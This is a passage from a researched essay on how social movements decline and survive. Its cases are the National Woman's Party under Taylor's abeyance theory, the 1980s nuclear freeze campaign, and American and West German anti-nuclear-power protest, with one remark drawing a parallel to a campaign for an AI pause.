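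Harvey's explanation is harder to separate from the idea that the women's organizations were just getting weaker. Harvey (1997), in *Women, Policy, and Party, 1920–1970*, attributes that idea to the sociologist Theda Skocpol. Most scholars doubt that women ever voted as a bloc nationally, but *The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups* found signs that they punished hostile politicians in some places. The study compared how support for sitting members of Congress changed between 1918 and 1920 in counties with different shares of women in the adult population. If new women voters were turning against conservatives, sitting members should have lost the most support in counties with the highest share of women. They did, but only in states where the suffrage movement was strongest. The losses hit members of both parties and lasted until at least the second election after suffrage.

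The study separated strong movements from weak ones by trying several cut-offs and using the first that produced large and statistically significant results, which increases the risk of a chance finding. If the result holds, politicians were right to be worried in 1921, and women's votes were dangerous to them because women were organized. The movement would then have lost much of its power when membership collapsed, even if the parties had done nothing. Harvey's account of the parties helps to explain why women's organizations didn't regain that power as more women voted.

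### Taylor's theory of abeyance

In a 1989 article, Taylor traced the links between the suffrage campaign and the feminism of the 1960s through the National Woman's Party. Many scholars had written as though the later movement came from nowhere, which Taylor called an "immaculate conception" view. The party had been the militant wing of the suffrage movement, and its members had picketed the White House and gone to prison. Its membership fell from about 60,000 in the last years of the suffrage campaign to about 4,000 by 1945.

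Johsua (2009), in *Abeyance structure*, explains that Taylor took the word "abeyance" from Ephraim Mizruchi, who had used it for the ways societies contain marginal and dissident groups to preserve order. Taylor was interested instead in how such groups preserve protest. The theory applies to a mass movement that has had some influence and then faces a hostile environment. Its most active members lose their supporters and become isolated. If they can't find enough other outlets for their skills, a small organization may give them a refuge. This abeyance structure keeps activists in touch and preserves their goals, tactics and shared identity until conditions improve.

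Taylor identified five features that help such an organization last:

- Temporality is the length of time that members stay. A small group of loyal people is better for survival than a larger one with high turnover. Paul helped to start the party in 1913, and members were still arguing about her leadership in 1947.
- Purposive commitment is attachment to the group's beliefs, goals and tactics, which keeps people from leaving when success is unlikely. The party began promoting the Equal Rights Amendment in the early 1920s, and Congress didn't pass it until 1972.
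- Exclusiveness means that the organization shrinks to a small and similar set of activists. The party had 627 active members in 1947 and 200 in 1952, and one member described it with approval as an "elect body".
- Centralization puts decisions in a few hands, which gives the group stability, coordination and technical expertise. The Nation's *Alice Paul Pulls the Strings* told of a pacifist who opposed disarmament, and young radicals who opposed the radical program, because Paul had given the word.
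- Culture gives members a way to make sense of their lives in a group that most people reject. The party bought a house on Capitol Hill in 1929, and the National Park Service's *A Woman's Place Is In the Sewall-Belmont House* tells the story of this headquarters. Over the years, members turned it into a shrine to feminist heroines.

Members needed that culture most after the Second World War, when a popular book, *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex*, dismissed feminists as severe neurotics. By then the party was the only group that still called itself feminist. It stayed small partly by choice. In 1947 and 1953, members fought over whether to recruit more widely. The leadership refused, and the party lost people in the quarrels, so it is hard to tell how much of its decline came from a hostile society and how much from its own rules.

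Scholars have since applied the theory elsewhere, including to peace groups that survived the 1980s. *Social movements in abeyance in non-democracies* (2015) used documents and 17 interviews to extend it to the women's movement in Franco's Spain. Johsua applies it to the Revolutionary Communist League, a French far-left party that grew quickly during the revolt of May 1968 and lost most of its activists in the 1980s. The League kept a minimum of activity going through its offices and printing press. Many members put their energy into trade unions and associations, which seemed more useful to them at the time, and helped to build the protest movements of the 1990s. Johsua suggests that these unions and associations were abeyance structures too, which Taylor's definition does not rule out. A movement's survivors may therefore be easiest to find in organizations with a different name and purpose.

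### What the party passed on

Taylor writes that members of the National Woman's Party played a crucial part in establishing President John F. Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and in adding sex to the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Party members also helped found the National Organization for Women, which became the largest organization of the new feminist movement. Four of the ten people who signed its original statement of purpose belonged to the party. The Equal Rights Amendment became one of the movement's main goals, and lobbyists for it met at the party's house in the 1970s.

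This is good evidence that people, a goal and a building passed from one movement to the next, but it doesn't show that the later movement needed them. The civil rights movement had shown what protest could achieve, and Staggenborg (1998) argues in *Social movement communities and cycles of protest* that the culture of a period of protest attracts many people who aren't responding to political opportunities. There is also a selection problem, because researchers notice the small groups that survived long enough to meet a new wave of activists, and it is difficult to count the groups that had all five features and still disbanded.

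### What survival cost

The exclusiveness that preserved the party also narrowed its membership and what it would fight for. Rupp and Taylor's *Survival in the Doldrums* describes a supportive community of mostly white, middle-class and upper-class women. After the 1920 election, Black women brought Paul verified cases of southern officials who had kept Black women from voting, and asked her party to help them get a federal investigation. Paul regarded this as a question of race rather than sex, and the party didn't take it up. The party's amendment also put it at odds with women who relied on protective labor laws.

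Taylor can fairly be defended as explaining how the group survived, rather than recommending it as a model. People with similar lives and beliefs find it easier to stay together when nobody else is interested. But exclusivity still has a drawback, because an exclusive group passes on its own version of the cause to the next generation.

Other scholars object to dividing feminism into waves with quiet periods between them. Faupel (2010), in *The Transformation of the U.S. Feminist Movement, 1910-2005*, criticizes researchers for too often assuming that the movement dissipated after its early gains. Andersen's history supports this criticism, since women's organizations won some federal laws and many more state laws during the 1920s. Staggenborg adds that researchers who look only at formal organizations miss much of what keeps a movement going. In her study of Bloomington, Indiana, she defines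 the movement's community to include feminist health clinics and women's music festivals.

Taylor and Crossley (2022), in *Abeyance*, accept that a declining movement hasn't necessarily disappeared, and describe a holding pattern in which it can still challenge the authorities. On this view, a period is quiet only compared with the peaks around it. Taylor and her critics disagree less than they seem to, because her article also attacked the idea that feminism had died and been reborn. They differ over how much we can infer about everyone else from one small party.

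Traci Sawyers and David Meyer's *Missed Opportunities* (1999) raised a more practical objection, that movements in abeyance miss chances to win policy changes. An organization that spends its effort holding its members together has less left for legislation, and may fail to notice when officials become more receptive. An earlier article on the antirape movement, Gornick and Meyer's *Changing Political Opportunity*, proposed judging a movement's success by changes in both policy and its prospects for further mobilization. By that standard, the League of Women Voters did well on policy in the early 1920s and then lost its biggest win. The National Woman's Party stayed together but waited half a century for Congress to pass its amendment, and too few states ratified it before the deadline.

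A group has to exist to use an opportunity. The National Woman's Party used one in 1964, when its members pressed Congress to add the word "sex" to the civil rights bill. A few hundred experienced women could help amend the bill, but they depended on a much larger movement to bring it before Congress.

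## The nuclear freeze campaign and its decline

In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze campaign, a large American movement, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It won almost every referendum it entered, and in 1983 the House of Representatives voted for a version of its proposal. Neither government adopted a freeze, but within two years of the House vote the campaign was shrinking. Most suffragists left their movement only after winning a constitutional amendment, whereas freeze supporters left after nonbinding votes and a change in how the president talked. The campaign is the closest historical parallel to one for an AI pause, because it asked rivals to stop at the same time from building a dangerous technology.

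### From a four-page proposal to a mass movement

Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, thought American peace groups needed a common goal they could reach. Several already wanted the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons unilaterally. In December 1979 she told a meeting of antinuclear activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* how she then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three peace organizations published in April 1980.

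According to Meyer, governments had found it fairly easy to turn back antinuclear movements by replacing the fear of nuclear war with the fear of a nuclear-armed enemy. The freeze proposal addressed this problem by asking both sides to stop, so that limits on American weapons would take effect only when similar limits applied to Soviet ones. Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then the general public, and finally take the issue into elections.

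Without waiting for the plan, local supporters put a freeze resolution on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, and it passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, adds that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. The national organizers wanted to look mainstream, so they turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St. Louis. Some of their activists came from campaigns against nuclear reactors.

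Maar attributes the campaign's sudden growth mainly to Reagan's policies. His administration proposed the largest peacetime defense budget in American history, and some officials talked openly about fighting and winning a limited nuclear war. In Tilly's terms, people were responding to a threat. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied in New York City, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. Forsberg told the crowd that until the arms race stopped, "we will not go home and be quiet."

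Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, estimates that the campaign had 1,800 local chapters and between 45,000 and 72,000 volunteers at its peak. The national office had 25 paid staff and a budget of $1.3 million a year, and state and local chapters employed the equivalent of another 55 people. The campaign was far larger than the one against nuclear testing two decades earlier, when the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) had 175 chapters and at most 7,000 volunteers. Even the higher estimate of freeze volunteers is less than a tenth of the crowd at the New York rally, so most people there probably had no continuing role in the campaign.

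### Votes without a freeze

In the fall of 1982, freeze proposals appeared on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties. Supporters won in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities. The ballots covered about a third of the American electorate, and Wittner calls them the largest referendum on a single issue in the country's history. In California, Reagan's home state, the proposal passed by 52 to 48 percent. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed a freeze, though none of these bodies had authority over nuclear weapons.

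The White House fought the campaign in public while borrowing some of its language. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the military, the State Department and the CIA who traveled around the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to instigate it, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet government directed or manipulated the movement. But in a memo that Maar found at Reagan's presidential library, an aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration would have to adopt the campaign's language to co-opt any significant part of the movement. In April 1982 Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them.

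In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed system to shoot down incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him the previous summer, partly as a reply to supporters of a freeze. The initiative let Reagan promise safety from nuclear weapons without an agreement to stop building them.

In May 1983, the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution that left the United States and the Soviet Union to decide "when and how" to freeze their arsenals. A week later, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. The Senate rejected a freeze in November. The Democrats put the idea in their 1984 platform, but Reagan easily defeated their candidate, Walter Mondale, and never negotiated a freeze.

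By the end of 1984, supporters could point to many state and local wins, a House vote, a party platform and a president who sounded more like them. But the United States and the Soviet Union were still building nuclear weapons. In terms of the thermostatic model, perceived policy had changed much more than actual policy.

### What fell, and when

Kleidman dates the campaign's decline from the House resolution and Reagan's re-election. It then lost paid staff, volunteers, chapters and influence, although he doesn't give numbers for the later years. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, and the combined group took the name Peace Action in 1993. SANE had also shrunk sharply after the test ban treaty of 1963, when a few paid staff and a handful of chapters kept it alive.

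The number of peace groups of all kinds was falling too. A national directory, which also counted the peace committees of churches and civic groups, listed 8,800 groups in its 1986 edition and 7,700 a year later. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) attributes the drop to declining activity in the late 1980s. Some of the missing groups may have changed address rather than closed, but a loss of one in eight in a single year is large.

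The decline in press coverage is harder to date. Wittner reports that coverage fell rapidly after 1983. In *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, Heaney (2024) counted *New York Times* articles that mentioned antinuclear protest. He found the most coverage between roughly 1977 and 1990, which he describes as the era of the freeze campaign. But Forsberg didn't propose the freeze until 1979, and a search for "antinuclear" also finds articles about protests against power plants. Those protests probably account for part of the long peak, so the count is compatible with Wittner's report.

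Fear of nuclear war followed a different course from the campaign. In a master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) averaged answers to 44 poll questions about the likelihood of nuclear war. About 40 percent of Americans thought one likely or inevitable in 1982, the highest figure of the period. The figure was 39 percent in 1983 and 22.5 percent in 1991. The questions differed in wording and in the time span they covered, so only the long-term fall is informative.

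People can fear a war without expecting one, however. One polling firm asked the same question in June and December 1983, and the share of people who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51 to 60 percent. In November 1985, nearly eight in ten worried at least a little. The campaign was losing volunteers while most of the public was still worried.

Fear alone evidently didn't bring people to meetings, and Powell's evidence suggests some reasons. In a 1981 *Newsweek* poll, 47 percent of people said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, while 18 percent said they thought and worried about it frequently. Other problems also felt more pressing. In November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In a poll the following month, 18 percent named nuclear war or arms control as the country's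 top concern, and 52 percent named the economy.

The kind of fear may also matter. Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman studied surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. Those who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics. Those who thought humanity would probably be annihilated were less interested in both. These are correlations among teenagers, but they suggest that a campaign can frighten people without making them more likely to join.

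Powell argues that the most frightening material of 1983 gave people little to do. In a Sunday magazine with tens of millions of readers, the astronomer Carl Sagan publicized "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block out the sun and destroy crops. He suggested that readers write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Writing a letter was a small response to the possible end of civilization, and it didn't connect readers with anyone who might ask them to do more.

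### Peace groups at the end of the Cold War

As the Cold War ended between 1989 and 1991, the danger that had kept the remaining peace groups going seemed to recede. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo's *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (1995) studied which of these groups disbanded. It used two national surveys, from 1988 and 1992, which Colwell and Bond describe in detail.

Colwell drew the original sample from the national directory of peace groups. She took all 492 that reported a yearly budget of at least $30,000 and a random 5 percent of the rest, which added 346 smaller groups. More than 400 groups answered in 1988. Four years later, a team that included Edwards and Marullo sent those groups a new questionnaire, and almost 250 replied. Roughly two in five did not reply, so at most about that share had closed.

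Researchers often find organizations through tax records, which would have missed many of the groups in this study. Colwell and Bond estimate that two-thirds of the smaller groups had no federal tax status. Including them matters because small groups without staff or legal standing are presumably among the easiest to dissolve.

| Median peace group | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Members, larger groups | 1,500 | 1,000 |
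| Members, smaller groups | 63 | 45 |
| Yearly spending, larger groups | $85,000 | $110,700 |
| Yearly spending, smaller groups | $6,250 | $2,800 |

Membership fell by about 30 percent in both the smaller and the larger groups. Median spending more than halved among the smaller groups but rose by about 10 percent after inflation among the larger ones. That increase doesn't necessarily mean any organization grew, since the median also rises when the poorest groups close or stop answering surveys.

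Colwell and Bond expected many of the younger groups to disappear and older ones to maintain an infrastructure for the next surge, much as in Taylor's theory of abeyance. The American Friends Service Committee, the Fellowship of Reconciliation, the War Resisters League and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had formed the core of peace activism since the First World War. But a substantial share of the groups in the 1988 survey were less than seven years old, so they dated from the years of the freeze.

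The groups' aims also changed. In 1988 both the larger and the smaller groups ranked the worldwide elimination of nuclear weapons among their three most important goals, but by 1992 neither did. Promoting social justice was then in the top three for both, and environmental goals had become more prominent. Among the larger groups, the share taking part in civil disobedience fell from 27 to 17 percent. Some of this was a reasonable response to events, such as the Persian Gulf War of 1991, which affected the groups more than the changes in the Soviet bloc did. But a large enough shift in aims is demobilization by Davenport's definition, and this shift left fewer people working on nuclear weapons.

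### Why supporters left

Judging by the dates, the campaign went through two separate declines. The later one is easier to explain, because the superpowers were reconciling and fewer Americans expected a nuclear war. Scholars disagree about the causes of the earlier one, which began in 1983 and 1984, when relations with the Soviet Union were very bad and worry about nuclear war was still high.

Meyer argues that the campaign declined, like other antinuclear campaigns, because political institutions seemed to be dealing with the problem. Kleidman reports that Meyer and others also criticized the campaign's staff for failing to keep up a sense of momentum after the setbacks of 1983 and 1984. The staff had in effect let politicians take over leadership, and volunteers no longer had an obvious role. In *Peace Protest and Policy*, Meyer (1993) also points out that protest against nuclear weapons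 fluctuated enormously over four decades while American policy stayed fairly stable. If policy hardly changed, something in the surrounding politics must have made people more or less willing to protest.

The House vote of May 1983 fits this account well, but the arms control talks fit it less well. Soviet negotiators walked out in late 1983 as new American missiles arrived in Europe, and negotiations didn't resume until March 1985. If ongoing talks had been what reassured people, their absence should have helped the campaign recruit in 1984. Meyer could reply that Congress, a sympathetic presidential candidate and milder speeches from Reagan were reassuring enough. Reagan's tone had clearly changed by 1984, when he gave a speech that imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple talking about their children.

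Maar puts more weight on the campaign's rapid growth and its move from local organizing to Washington. Politicians could win votes by endorsing a popular idea, then weaken the resolution and vote for the MX a week later. Earlier, the California campaign had spent about $2 million on advertising for its referendum, but one activist complained that it hadn't built a network that could produce 100 letters at a moment's notice or find twenty people to sit in at a congressman's office. Such a network would have helped the campaign punish members of Congress for their votes on the MX.

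The turn to elections had been planned, though. Forsberg and Sommaripa had made it the last step of their 1980 plan, which ended in 1984. When the campaign's electoral arm, Freeze Voter '84, failed to defeat Reagan, local chapters had no further step to take. Kleidman observes that the founders of the big peace campaigns attracted supporters by offering an effort that looked short and winnable. This is a sensible way to recruit people, but after November 1984 the freeze no longer looked short or winnable.

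Maar also argues that missile defense took momentum away from the campaign, and that support for a freeze began to wane after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. The polls only partly support this. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor of a freeze and 20 percent against, almost the same as in 1982. A drop in the last few months might not show in a yearly average, but Reagan's missile defense speech in March doesn't seem to have turned many people against a freeze. It may instead have persuaded some supporters that they no longer needed to work for one. As with the environment in the 1970s, approval did not reliably predict how many people would take part.

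Disputes inside the coalition probably made matters worse. Harold Willens, who financed much of the California campaign, angered activists in Northern California by making decisions in Los Angeles and expecting everyone else to follow them. The Catholic bishops endorsed a freeze, but some Catholics objected to placing it above abortion, and an anonymous memo circulated in the White House recommended emphasizing abortion to divide Catholics. Pam Solo, a senior member of the freeze staff, later blamed power struggles, poor communication and a lack of clear direction. However, most of these quarrels were already under way in 1982, when the campaign was growing and winning, so they can't explain why it declined when it did. They may explain why its leaders found it so hard to agree on what to do next.

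### Did the campaign succeed?

Wittner offers a more favorable account, in which the campaign largely got what it wanted. McFarlane recalled that officials feared the campaign would undermine support in Congress for new weapons and might affect the 1984 election. In the fall of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might go to see Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, met often with Western peace activists and credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking.

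In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating all of their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It achieved more than any vote the campaign had won, since both sides had to destroy weapons they had already deployed. But it wasn't a freeze, because it covered one class of missile and left both countries free to build others.

It is uncertain how much credit the campaign deserves for the 1987 INF Treaty. Reagan's administration had proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles before the movement reached its peak, though most observers then thought the offer was a way to stall. Historians such as Paul Lettow emphasize Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. After November 1984 Reagan would not face another election, so fear of pro-freeze voters can't have been his main reason for signing. If the movement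 mattered in 1987, it was probably through its influence on Gorbachev and through positions Reagan had adopted earlier, when he was under more pressure.

Meyer makes the more modest and more defensible claim that protest movements helped keep the number of MX missiles and B-1 bombers below what planners had wanted, and slowed their construction. He also thinks the return to arms control under Reagan gave Gorbachev room to continue his reforms. Activists had trouble celebrating these results because they had asked for much more.

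The treaty came too late to explain why people left the campaign in 1984. At most, it made a revival less likely. The campaign was merging with another group by the time governments started to reduce their arsenals.

### The weapons after the movement

American and Russian stockpiles fell sharply after the Cold War, but the threat remained. At the start of 2023, nine countries still had more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, about 89 percent of them owned by the United States and Russia. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty that capped the two countries' long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026.

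Political parties lost interest in arms control well before then. Heaney read every Democratic and Republican platform from 1944 to 2020 and found that both parties largely stopped mentioning their support for arms control after 1992. The 1984 Democratic platform was the most antinuclear that either party had adopted. After Mondale lost that year's election, the Democrats seem to have left the subject to the Republicans for the rest of the 1980s and the 1990s. By 1996 the parties were talking mainly about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries or to terrorists.

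Heaney thinks proliferation is harder to organize around than the freeze was. Americans who wanted a freeze could demand that their own government negotiate a deal with one other government. They have no comparable way to pressure North Korea, and no simple proposal would stop every country from acquiring a bomb. Both parties also oppose proliferation, so campaigners can't easily make it an election issue.

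He also found that protest received more coverage under Republican presidents and after Republican platforms that were more favorable to nuclear weapons. The data include only 19 elections, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the history of the freeze campaign, which grew when a president alarmed people and shrank as he began to sound more reasonable.

Private funders have pulled back too. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risks, announced that it would stop making grants in the field. It did so after a review cast doubt on whether its program could reach its goals, not because it believed the danger had passed. Groups that rely on a few large donors can therefore lose their income when a problem looks solved or when progress looks too slow.

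Heaney describes the antinuclear movement as "mostly in abeyance" since the end of the Cold War. Coverage rose slightly in 2011 and 2012, but largely because of other causes, such as the Arab Spring and the Occupy Wall Street protests. Meyer doubts that *Oppenheimer*, the 2023 film about the scientist who led the development of the atomic bomb, could play the political role that *The Day After* did. Nothing in 2023 resembled the situation in 1983, when a mass movement was already organizing discussions and the White House felt it had to respond to *The Day After* with newspaper articles and a telephone line for questions.

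Peace Action and some of the older pacifist groups are still active. Meyer argues that organizers can't create the conditions for a mass movement, so their groups have to last through the quiet years and be ready when conditions change. He lists the failure of an arms control treaty at the end of the 1970s among the events that have set off antinuclear protest. The end of New START could be another, if enough people notice it.

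## Opposition to nuclear power after reactor orders stopped

Some of the people who built the freeze campaign had learned to organize by opposing nuclear power plants. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, and builders started no new ones until 2013. This looked like a victory for the earlier movement, but utilities gave up on reactors mainly because the plants cost too much and people were buying less electricity than forecast. No national law had forced them to stop. By the time the industry began to recover in the 2020s, the mass movement had been gone for decades. In West Germany, by contrast, opponents kept finding new targets, and tens of thousands of them protested again in 2010 when the government undid part of what they had won.

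### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 259 reactors that American utilities and government agencies had ordered since 1953. Utilities canceled 124 of them.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 |
| 1965–1971 | 116 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1995 | 0 | 71 |

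Reactor orders had nearly stopped before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted, though many accounts blame the accident for the halt. By then, utilities had canceled 53 reactors, and they had ordered only two in the previous year. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, an analysis by Koomey and Nate Hultman, adds that utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

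Koomey and Hultman consider slower growth in electricity demand one of the most important causes. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, demand grew by around 7 percent a year, fast enough to double every ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed to around 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years. A reactor took at least five years to build, so utilities had already committed to plants for demand that never materialized. They normally aimed for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand required, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more.

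Inflation also made it harder for utilities to raise capital, and reactors needed more of it than other power plants did. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost*, utilities had put off construction of 70 reactors by the end of September 1974. Interest rates peaked at about 20 percent around 1980. The industry had added to its costs by starting construction of some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, which led to expensive changes later.

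Utilities had canceled about 100 reactors by the end of 1982. They cited lower forecasts of demand for about half of them and trouble raising money for 44. They also cited changing regulations for 37, but never as the only reason. State authorities forced only six of the cancellations by refusing permission, and some of those refusals were also about cost or demand. The explanations are the utilities' own, and executives may have preferred blaming regulators to admitting that their forecasts were wrong.

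Protest could still have contributed indirectly. At an interest rate of 15 percent, delaying a plant that has already cost $1 billion by a year adds $150 million in interest. Opponents who slowed a project with lawsuits or demands for safety changes could therefore add much more to its cost in 1980 than in 1965, when rates were lower. Tom Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the movement more credit than Koomey and Hultman do. In The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), he calls it a major reason the country never built the 1,000 reactors that political leaders had promised.

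Kolb's study of 18 industrial democracies up to the 1986 Chernobyl accident is some help in choosing between these views. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, he argues that protest did help to shrink nuclear programs, and that it could do so by disrupting construction, winning in court or changing what the public wanted. The outcome depended on public opinion, conflict among elites, political institutions and how achievable the movement's goal was. His summary does not name the strength of mobilization as a decisive factor. That fits the American case, where the same protesters would probably have achieved less against utilities with cheap credit and fast-growing demand.

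The timing also limits how much the mass protests could have contributed to the decline in reactor orders. Orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, and the best-known protest group, the Clamshell Alliance, did not form until 1976. Local opponents had been intervening in licensing cases for years before that, but site occupations became common only after orders had collapsed.

### The Clamshell Alliance

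In 1976 the federal government issued a construction permit for two reactors at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, despite opposition from local towns. That July, a Seabrook residents' group and 14 other citizens' groups founded the Clamshell Alliance, according to *Civil disobedience at Seabrook*, which The Harvard Crimson published during an occupation of the site the following spring. On August 1, 18 members walked onto the site and were arrested. Three weeks later, ten times as many people returned.

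On April 30, 1977, about 2,000 people occupied the site. Police arrested 1,415 of them, and hundreds stayed in National Guard armories for almost two weeks in solidarity over bail. According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, a history by a former staff member, participants had trained in nonviolence and joined "affinity groups", small groups whose members looked after one another and made decisions together. Activists from Maine to California soon founded similar alliances.

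The alliance split the next year over an offer from the state's attorney general, Tom Rath, to allow a legal demonstration on the site if everyone agreed to leave afterwards. Residents who had received threats for letting protesters camp on their land welcomed the offer. When the alliance accepted, members committed to direct action complained that the decision had broken its rules on consensus. The legal rally drew almost 20,000 people, including many locals who would never have risked arrest. It was by far the largest event the alliance had held at Seabrook, but the two sides never reconciled. Faced with Tarrow's choice between softening and hardening, the alliance's leaders had softened, and they lost their most committed activists as a result.

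### Growth and decline after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island brought many new people into the movement. In June 1979, about 18,000 marched on the unfinished Shoreham plant on Long Island, and police arrested 571. In September, a rally in New York City drew around 200,000. The accident had made the danger easier to imagine, and the industry had lost credibility because it had assured the public that nothing like it could happen.

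At Seabrook, the accident deepened the split. Some activists wanted to occupy the site again, which now meant cutting through fences. When the alliance wouldn't approve this, they formed a separate group and tried anyway in 1979 and 1980, using bolt cutters, grappling hooks and wooden shields. Police drove them back instead of arresting them in large numbers, and this time the public was more sympathetic to the state. The protesters had also lost a useful opponent when the governor who had jailed the 1977 occupiers lost his seat to Hugh Gallen, a moderate Democrat who won largely by opposing the utility's plan to raise electricity rates to pay for the plant.

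Many activists moved on to the campaign against nuclear weapons, which seemed more urgent after 1980. Others in New Hampshire went into electoral politics, the labor movement or renewable energy businesses. Construction at Seabrook then continued for most of a decade without mass protest.

The physical danger the movement had warned about grew during these years. Utilities were still finishing reactors they had ordered before 1974, and the number licensed to operate rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 at the end of 1990, while the nuclear share of the country's electricity rose from 11 to 19 percent. People near an unfinished plant would soon live beside a working one. But the prospect of hundreds more reactors had receded, so people who lived far from any planned site had less reason to fear that one would be built nearby.

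In the mid-1980s, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider". Organizers could hardly sustain a national campaign against plants that no company wanted to build.

### Local fights and watchdog groups

Without new reactor orders, opponents concentrated on individual plants and on the officials who controlled licenses, rates and waste. Their results depended heavily on whether state and local governments supported them. At Shoreham, Suffolk County refused to help plan an evacuation. The plant cost about $6 billion and received its full license in April 1989, but shut two months later without ever selling power commercially.

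Seabrook's opponents also argued that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and protesters began climbing the fences again. But Governor John Sununu supported the plant, and it received its license in March 1990. The Clamshell Alliance gradually dissolved. Still, the opponents had partly succeeded. In 1972 the utility had planned two reactors for $973 million. It canceled one and went bankrupt, and the Sun Journal reports that the other cost $6.5 billion.

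Arguments about electricity rates gave opponents allies who did not particularly fear radiation, because customers could object to paying for a plant they considered unnecessary. The Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, founded in California in 2005, still relies mainly on such arguments, which it makes against the Diablo Canyon plant before state agencies such as the Public Utilities Commission. This work requires lawyers and people who can read a utility's accounts, but it rarely requires many supporters to turn out.

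The industry also had no permanent place to put its used fuel. In 1976 California banned new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste, and other states passed similar laws. By 2001 the national public was paying little attention to nuclear energy. Williams explains in *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* that attention returned after the September 11 attacks, when people worried about terrorists striking nuclear plants, and as Congress and several states argued over where to store the waste.

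A few organizations kept experienced people working on the subject throughout. Paul Gunter, one of the first 18 people arrested at Seabrook, spent almost 20 years monitoring reactors for the Nuclear Information and Resource Service in Washington. In 2007 he joined Beyond Nuclear, which he had helped to start. These groups closely resemble Taylor's abeyance structures, though their members needed technical knowledge as much as a refuge.

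### Why the West German movement could return

The West German movement began with a clear local victory. In February 1975, farmers and other opponents occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village near the French border. They built a camp there, and the authorities eventually postponed construction indefinitely. Their success inspired the organizers at Seabrook.

Christian Joppke compared the American and West German movements in *Mobilizing Against Nuclear Energy* (1993) and emphasized how differently the two states treated their opponents. Americans could intervene in licensing hearings, sue, or put a question on a state ballot, so their opposition split into many specialized efforts. In West Germany, the government and established parties were united behind nuclear power, and many opponents came to see the conflict as one with the state itself. Dieter Rucht warned against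 relying too much on this kind of explanation. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), which also covers France, he concluded that the usual idea of political opportunity was too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics in the three countries.

A more concrete difference is that German opponents kept having new targets to protest. West German utilities were still building reactors in the 1980s, and the government wanted a plant to reprocess used fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The industry abandoned that plant in 1989 after years of protest. From 1995, trains carried containers of waste to a storage site at Gorleben in Lower Saxony, and thousands of people turned out to block them. Each transport had a date and a route, so organizers could prepare for it and recruit new people. American opponents had nothing similar once construction ended.

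The movement also had supporters whom conservative politicians couldn't easily dismiss. In openDemocracy's *Germany's nuclear endgame*, Rucht describes the local protesters as the conservatives' own constituency, people with jobs and families who voted Christian Democrat. Former industry scientists gave the movement expertise. Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power* describes Klaus Traube, a nuclear manager who began to doubt the technology after a minor human error caused an accident at a German reactor, and whom Three Mile Island made a full opponent. He then advised both the movement and the Social Democrats, one of the two largest parties, a sign that the elite agreement of the 1970s was breaking up.

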